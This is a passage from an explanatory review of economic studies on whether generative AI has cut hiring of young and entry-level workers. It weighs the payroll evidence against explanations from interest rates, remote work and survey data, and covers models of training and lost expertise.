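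In an earlier reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as expensive loans or too much hiring in 2021. Measured this way, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they conceded that earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other factors.

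The August revision weakened this check. After the team improved the way it matches job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates still pointed in the same direction but varied more depending on which firms were included. The headline figure is now the raw 19%, which is easier to understand but does not control for other factors.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A slowdown that started in early 2022 must have had another cause at first, since no model could have replaced many juniors then. But Frank and colleagues' LinkedIn data end in December 2024 and their unemployment data in October 2025, so they can't rule out that AI has since taken over as a cause. Their claims data also combine all ages, so a gap that affects only the youngest workers would be hard to see.

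### Interest rates and the hiring boom

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and companies that rely on cheap capital cut back. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who work for Google, analysed 238 million job advertisements and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

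They also doubt that companies could have replaced juniors so fast. Almost half of the fall that the original Stanford study reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT's business version, with its promises about data security, did not come out until that August. Late in 2023, fewer than one in ten large companies planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

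A company might stop hiring before it uses any AI, because it expects AI to improve. But Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do didn't change their hiring plans, even though they raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group first, even if it applies equally to every age and has nothing to do with AI. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody joins or leaves. The 22-to-25 group shrinks from 400 people to 300, because last year's 25-year-olds have moved up and no new 22-year-olds have replaced them. The 26-to-30 group stays at 500, since it gains 100 people from the younger group and loses 100 to the older one.

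Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that workers aged out of the youngest group at about the same rate throughout their study. They found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, and in jobs that don't require a degree, where fewer people start at 22. They also argue that firms have cut hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs so far that they no longer replace those who move up, and haven't done so for other groups.

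Their reply on interest rates relies on estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to rate changes. By those estimates, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others, since construction workers are among the most sensitive and have very low AI exposure. Controlling for rate sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 points. But the estimates date from before 2020 and mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may not reflect how higher rates affected software companies in 2022.

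Frank and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a different method. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the period after ChatGPT adds almost nothing to their explanation of unemployment risk, but when they leave the interest rate out, that period appears to matter a lot. This is a good reason to distrust any study that simply compares the years before and after November 2022. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for 2025 and 2026, when they had come down from their peak but the Stanford gap kept growing.

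Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and from 2022 a change in US tax law made them spread the deduction for software development costs over five years. Both should mainly have hurt technology jobs. But excluding computer occupations from the Stanford data leaves the gap essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

### Did remote work hurt beginners?

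Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) argue in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* that employers have avoided inexperienced staff because beginners are harder to train remotely. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while for older graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The rise for young graduates came from occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. By the paper's rough calculation, remote work explains 64% of the rise.

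Records from one large company also make the mechanism plausible. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed during the pandemic. When the offices reopened, it resumed hiring them, but only for teams that sat together. It continued to prefer experienced recruits for teams spread over several places.

The economists also found that an occupation's exposure to AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment in 2022–24, according to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). In the Stanford data, though, exposure still matters, because controlling for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 points to between 15 and 17.

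AI and remote work are hard to separate as explanations because they affect so many of the same jobs. Only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth least exposed to AI. Remote work is a more plausible explanation for the years up to 2024 than for the period since then, because it jumped in 2020 and has stayed high, and a steady level of remote work doesn't easily explain a gap that keeps widening.

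### Advertisements for junior and senior posts

If AI were replacing beginners in particular, companies should have cut advertisements for junior posts more than for senior ones. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tests this using advertisements from 2018 to 2025 and a measure of occupations' exposure to AI based on actual Claude use. Vacancies in exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the decline began before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, junior and senior vacancies moved roughly in parallel.

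Headlines that cover only junior vacancies therefore need some caution. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September that vacancies in New York City pointed to a "bloodbath" for new computer science graduates. That could be true even if experienced programmers had just as much trouble finding a new job.

Advertisements are also a poor measure of hiring. Companies sometimes advertise jobs they don't much intend to fill, and AI has made advertisements very easy to write. The labels "junior" and "senior" come from software that reads job titles and descriptions, whereas payrolls record who got the job and how old they are. The New York Fed's result weakens the claim that companies set out to hire fewer beginners, but it doesn't overturn the payroll data.

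### Government data on hiring

The Stanford sample overrepresents large firms and manufacturers relative to the US economy. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses official records that match workers with employers, so its data don't depend on which firms buy ADP's services. Because the records don't show occupations, Tucker compares industries within each state by how exposed they are to AI.

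In the most exposed fifth of these groups, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT came out. Over the next ten quarters, their employment there fell by 12%, mainly because of the drop in hiring, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Exposure is linked to fewer young hires in most parts of the economy.

The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but fewer people were being hired than before, because the rate is the number of hires divided by the number of employees, and there were fewer employees. For example, if an industry had 100 young workers and hired 40 a year, and now has 88 and hires 35, its hiring rate is still about 40%, but it hires five fewer people a year.

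Tucker estimates that unexpected interest rate changes up to 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring. That would leave about nine of the 12 points to be explained by AI and other factors, such as remote work and rising education levels. Like the other studies, this one shows some trends changing around the start of the pandemic. The immediate drop is also hard to reconcile with how slowly companies adopted AI, unless many of them stopped hiring in anticipation.

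Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, found something similar in a household survey. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start work in exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022, according to *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026). The result was only just statistically significant, and there was no such fall among older workers. McCrory has nonetheless argued that AI hasn't materially raised unemployment. Anthropic sells AI, so its incentives are mixed, but this finding doesn't help its image.

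### National surveys show a smaller gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their ADP data against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25 was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey. The survey gap could be due to chance.

ADP and the survey disagree more in some sectors than in others. In professional, information and financial services they nearly agree: the exposed occupations grew more slowly than the others by 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the exposed occupations grew more slowly by only 7.4 points in ADP, but faster by 24.5 points in the survey. Part of this disagreement may come from the Census Bureau's new immigration estimates, which changed how it weights the survey's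 answers.

The Stanford figures look about right for graduates seeking office jobs at banks or software companies. But they are probably too high for the whole country, because some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, such as hospitals or new small firms.

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. Its *Class of 2026* finds that 85% of young college graduates work in the four broad occupation groups, out of seven, that have grown most since 2023. Young graduates work in occupations far more exposed to AI than those of young people without degrees, yet unemployment has risen by similar amounts for both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the main cause, one would expect unemployment to have risen more among graduates.

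Neither the growth figures nor the comparison by education rules out a fall in junior hiring. The growth figures cover workers of all ages, and the Stanford study also found that exposed occupations grew overall while employment of their youngest workers fell. Education is also a rough measure of exposure, as bank tellers and clerks without degrees are exposed too. But the comparison shows that much of young people's trouble in the job market has little to do with AI, since it also affects those whose jobs AI barely changes.

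### Denmark

Denmark has better data because researchers there can match survey answers to official records of pay and employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used 2023 and 2024 surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. It found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

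Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that employment of early-career workers had fallen in Denmark as well, but the study found that workplaces that adopted AI hadn't created or cut jobs at a different rate from the rest. A study of American firms that adopted AI did find a relative fall in junior employment. Frank and colleagues report that a second round of Danish data shows nearly universal chatbot use in workplaces that support it, and still no measurable effect on earnings.

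This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on the pay and hours of Danes who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about American graduates in 2026. The original surveys took place before agents could finish long tasks, and comparing workplaces can't detect a loss that affects all employers in an occupation at once.

### Results since the summer of 2026

In June, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year before, while in the least exposed jobs it hadn't changed, according to ADP Research, which now publishes monthly figures with Stanford. In July the fall was 3%, the 34th monthly decline in a row, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. ADP Research dates the first of these declines to October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, which fits a slow effect of AI better than an instant one.

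Growth in less exposed jobs used to account for almost half of the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs. That growth has faded, at least in the least exposed occupations, and the gap now widens mainly because exposed jobs are shrinking. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

The update of 21 October in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that the declines for the youngest workers have deepened. It also breaks them down by sex:

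| Change over the past year, ages 22 to 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed fifth | −3.6% | +1.1% |

In occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen more among young women than among young men, and more young women work in these occupations. But young women have also lost jobs in the least exposed occupations, where AI is unlikely to be the cause.

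The dashboard also shows the first faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. Ageing alone might produce some of this, as the small groups of juniors that firms hired in 2023 and 2024 get older. Models may also have begun to take over work that used to go to people with several years' experience. The monthly figures can't yet distinguish between these two explanations.

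## Why would juniors lose work while seniors keep it?

In the Stanford payroll data, only young workers have fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. Yet in several experiments AI has helped beginners most, as it did in the customer service study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. A beginner with a good tool costs less than a veteran and may do nearly as well, so one might expect employers to want more beginners.

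Part of the answer may be that experiments give everyone the AI tool, while workers on the job choose whether to use it. Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that economy-wide data, unlike the experiments, show larger benefits for higher-skilled and better-paid workers. In one survey, only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI. This may explain why juniors gain less at work than in experiments, but it doesn't explain why firms would hire fewer of them.

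### Faster workers with fewer tasks

Experiments that give novices and experts the same task measure who speeds up more with a language model, but an employer can also give the task to the language model instead of either worker. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) includes this option in an economic model of a firm where juniors do the simpler tasks and seniors the more complex ones.

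Suppose a team writes a fixed number of reports a month, using 400 hours of junior time and 200 hours of senior time. When the team adopts AI, three things happen:

- **Displacement.** The AI takes over the search for data, which used to take juniors 150 hours.
- **Productivity.** Juniors draft 25% faster, so drafting takes 200 hours instead of 250.
- **Reallocation.** With the AI's help, juniors can do 40 hours of analysis that seniors used to do.

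Junior time falls from 400 hours to 240, and senior time from 200 to 160. Each junior is more productive, as in the experiments, but the team needs 40% less junior time, and only reallocation creates work for juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger show that if a firm needs its tasks in a roughly fixed mix, as a report needs both data and a draft, demand for juniors falls unless reallocation is large.

They looked for these effects in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms, using a language model to match each advertisement to the government's list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in junior advertisements at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. Senior advertisements showed no such change. This is some evidence of displacement, though the result was only borderline significant. They found no sign that tasks typical of seniors had moved into junior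 advertisements, which is the one effect that would help juniors.

The example also assumes that the team writes no more reports than before. If clients ordered two-thirds more reports, the team would need all its junior hours again, but few employers expect growth on that scale. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they expected AI to raise output per employee by 1.4% over three years, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. This means they expected about half of the gain to go into more output and half into fewer staff.

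### Textbook knowledge and experience

A popular explanation is that models have learned what juniors know. A new accountant has codified knowledge, such as the depreciation rules, and a model was trained on the same rules. The manager also has tacit knowledge, such as knowing that one client always books its repairs late, and needs it to check the work of a junior or a model.

The Stanford payroll study gave this explanation only mixed support. Hosseini and Lichtinger add evidence from Claude conversations covering 387 occupations. In occupations typical of juniors, people hand the task over to Claude in more than half of the classified conversations. In occupations typical of seniors, they do so in 40%, and more often refine the work with Claude or have it check theirs. This fits the idea that seniors supply judgment while the model supplies the draft, but it may also just mean that models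 aren't yet good enough to take over the seniors' tasks.

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which part of a job a machine takes over. If it takes the simple part, the remaining work takes more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people can do the job. If it takes the difficult part, more people can do the job and pay falls. On this theory, models hurt beginners when they do the routine work and leave the judgment to people. A model that supplied the judgment could help beginners and threaten seniors instead.

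### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared employment at firms that adopted AI with employment at other firms, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 281,111 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms met this definition. They counted a post as junior if the data supplier, Revelio Labs, classified it as entry-level or junior, whatever the worker's age.

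Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it had fallen about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. The junior decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter. They hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so this is a fall of about 25%. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe it as a fall of about 80%, but that is much too high because they divide by 5.06, which appears to be the average for all firms.

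The lower figure also fits the employment result. About one fewer junior left each adopter per quarter, so the net loss was about three juniors a quarter, or 18 over six quarters. That is about 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

A firm that replaces fewer of its departing juniors avoids the cost of redundancies and keeps the people who already know its clients. Yotzov and colleagues found that, in a subsample of British firms that expected AI to reduce their staff, about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

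Swedish data show a similar pattern. ProMarket reports that the decline among workers aged 22 to 25 came almost entirely from reduced hiring, and that the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Sweden's legal restrictions on dismissals are probably not the main reason, because American employers can dismiss people far more easily and have also mainly cut hiring.

### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

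The firms that adopted AI were already very different from the others.

| Average over 2015–2025 | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors' share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |

Large technology firms might have cut their junior intake after 2022 even without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly account for this by comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and by allowing separate trends for juniors and seniors in each industry. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021, but rates rose far less in those years than in 2022 and 2023.

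Junior employment also began to fall when only roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had advertised for an integrator, since only about 30 firms a month placed their first such advertisement before 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to do the work soon. When they instead date adoption by each firm's first advertisement, junior employment is stable beforehand and falls by 8% over the next eight quarters. That supports a link with adoption, but it doesn't explain why the fall began while so few firms had advertised.

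Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found the opposite in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, using workforce records from the same supplier. They matched the records of 21,559 US firms with payments to AI companies through Ramp, which processes business expenses. Two of the three economists work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs. They compared firms that started paying for AI with similar firms that started later. Over the following two years, the heaviest spenders increased total staff by about 10% and entry-level staff by 12%. Lighter spenders showed no clear change.

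These heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees, about ten of them in entry-level posts, so a 12% rise means about one extra person. They were also growing quickly before they adopted AI, with median growth of 8.9% in the previous year, compared with 1.6% among firms that never adopted it. Kharazian and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using later adopters as the comparison group, but the heavy spenders' staff numbers still differed detectably from that group's in three of the 11 pre-adoption months checked.

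Both studies could be right about their own firms. A small software company that spends heavily on coding agents may be winning customers and need more people, while a company of 500 may use AI to do the same work with fewer new hires. Neither result necessarily holds for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that comparing adopters with other firms also misses effects on the wider market. If an adopter takes customers from a rival that then stops hiring, the adopter appears to create jobs, and the rival's lost jobs make AI's effect on employment look even better.

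Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% at European firms, with no fall in total employment. Junior hiring could still have fallen, because a firm can replace juniors with seniors and stay the same size.

### What employers say AI has done

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of executives said that AI had not changed their firm's employment over the past three years. In the US Census Bureau's survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered, 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI.

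These answers are compatible with a real loss of junior jobs. If adopters have 9% fewer juniors, and juniors are 41% of their staff, they have lost less than 4% of their staff. Adopters account for about 16% of employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, so the loss is about 0.6% of total employment in that data. A finance director whose firm hired 11 trainees instead of 15 may not attribute the drop to AI, or may not want to say so.

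Surveys disagree about how many firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% do, while the Census Bureau found 18%, or 32% when larger firms are given more weight. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, attribute such gaps mostly to how surveys ask the question. The Census Bureau's figures are also uncertain because only about 10% of the businesses it contacted responded.

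How firms use AI matters more for employment than whether they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that employment fell more often at firms that used AI in more business functions, such as marketing and IT, and invested more in it. After accounting for this, it found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. Most firms that used AI used it in three functions or fewer, so the effect on employment could grow as they extend it to more.

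Executives also expect larger cuts than they have made so far. British firms surveyed in early 2025 expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies expected to cut routine clerical posts more, while smaller ones expected to add more technical posts. A graduate who wants an office job may therefore need to look at smaller firms and have different skills.

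### Who pays for a beginner's training?

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach skills that a worker can take to a rival. Firms have solved this problem by having juniors do work that brings in money while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year lawyer. If a model reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

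*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) analyses when such a bargain can survive. In its model, as Kellogg Insight (2026) explains, trainees can't pay for their training in advance or credibly promise to pay later, so the firm recovers its costs through their work. AI makes the trainee's simple work less valuable but can also make a fully trained person more productive, which Rayo calls "a race between the two".

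In the revised version of *Training in the Age of AI*, training is certain to remain at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who barely outperforms AI. A simplified version of the bargain, in which trainees work unpaid, shows where *e* comes from.

If the firm taught everything at once, the trainee would leave. So it teaches only as much as it can while staying remains worth as much as leaving. Suppose training lasts *T* years, the interest rate is *r*, and a fully trained person produces *Y* a year. At time *t*, the trainee can then produce at most

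Y × e^(−r(T − t))

The trainee's output grows at the interest rate. Discounted to the start of the training, everything the trainee produces for the firm is worth

T × Y × e^(−rT)

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. At an interest rate of 10%, the firm would train people for ten years, during which their output would grow by a factor of *e*, from about 37% of an expert's output to 100%.

If AI alone can produce 25% of what an expert does, even a new trainee outperforms it, and trainees can keep exchanging work for training. If AI can produce 60%, a trainee below that level has nothing to offer the firm. The firm has to teach them past 60% straight away, leaving only about five years of gradual training. It therefore earns less from the trainee, and it has less reason to train anyone as AI gets closer to the expert's level.

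### Fewer experts later

A firm that stops training juniors can still hire experts from its competitors for a while, but if every firm stops training them, there will eventually be too few experts. Ide (2025) models this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Novices do routine tasks alongside experts, learn from the best expert they meet or from an idea of their own, and become experts themselves. Each firm saves money by giving routine tasks to machines, but the harm from having fewer skilled experts falls on later generations, so the market automates too much entry-level work.

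Ide estimates the annual loss of growth, in percentage points, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here *g* is normal growth in output per person (2%), *a* is the share of entry-level work that AI automates, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%). *T* is the length of each career stage (20 years), and *θ* describes how much experts differ in tacit knowledge (0.5).

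| Entry-level work automated | Immediate gain in output | Annual loss of growth | Output in 2100 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | about 0.05 points | −2.72% |
| 30% | 7% | about 0.35 points | −14.15% |

In both cases the lost growth cancels the immediate gain within 20 years. Ide presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out any help AI gives to innovation, and it assumes that firms use AI only to automate and that all entry-level tasks teach something. If trainees learn nothing from copying figures between spreadsheets, firms can automate that work without losing future experts.

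Ide also considers co-pilots, which are AI systems that give experts advice. Co-pilots can partly make up for missing experience, but novices who expect to rely on them may put less effort into learning. Tools that help novices avoid mistakes without replacing the novices don't involve this trade-off, because the novices still work with experts.

The argument is weaker if models can soon do the experts' work too. A trainee who starts in 2026 might be ready to run a team in the early 2030s, and a firm that expects models to do that job by then will see little reason to train anyone. Ide thinks people's tacit knowledge is unlikely to become entirely irrelevant. Firms that cut training are counting on it becoming irrelevant, or on someone else training the experts they need.

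### Employers that still want beginners

Some employers, however, plan to hire more juniors. In 2023 IBM planned to pause hiring for jobs that AI might do, and expected AI to replace about 7,800 posts. In February 2026 it announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the US. It had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers. IBM sells AI products and consulting, so it benefits from the message that companies can use AI and still hire juniors. If its entry-level intake was small, it may still be small after tripling.

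British employers are divided. Close to a fifth of the 1,500 business leaders in a 2026 Open University survey had stopped entry-level recruitment, mostly because of AI, according to The News International. But 45% were using AI to help juniors finish tasks faster, and almost a quarter thought it was creating new jobs. AI had affected hiring practices at 51% of firms, which could include using it to screen applicants.

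Employers are also changing what they ask of juniors. At FDM Group, which trains graduates and places them with other companies, junior staff in software development coordinate AI agents as well as human colleagues. Some banks are considering graduates in psychology and law instead of finance, according to Lucy Beaumont of the assessment company SHL. That would make sense if models already have most of the codified knowledge finance graduates bring.

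Beaumont also describes companies changing from pyramids into "diamonds", with most staff in the middle and few at the bottom. This shape is hard to maintain without recruiting from other firms, because today's mid-level staff started at the bottom. The redesigned jobs could help if beginners learn by supervising models what they used to learn by doing the work. But Tobias Green, whose London agency has one junior running five accounts with AI, argues that if AI takes the tedious tasks, juniors will learn only how to instruct AI. The new roles are too recent for anyone to know whether he is right.
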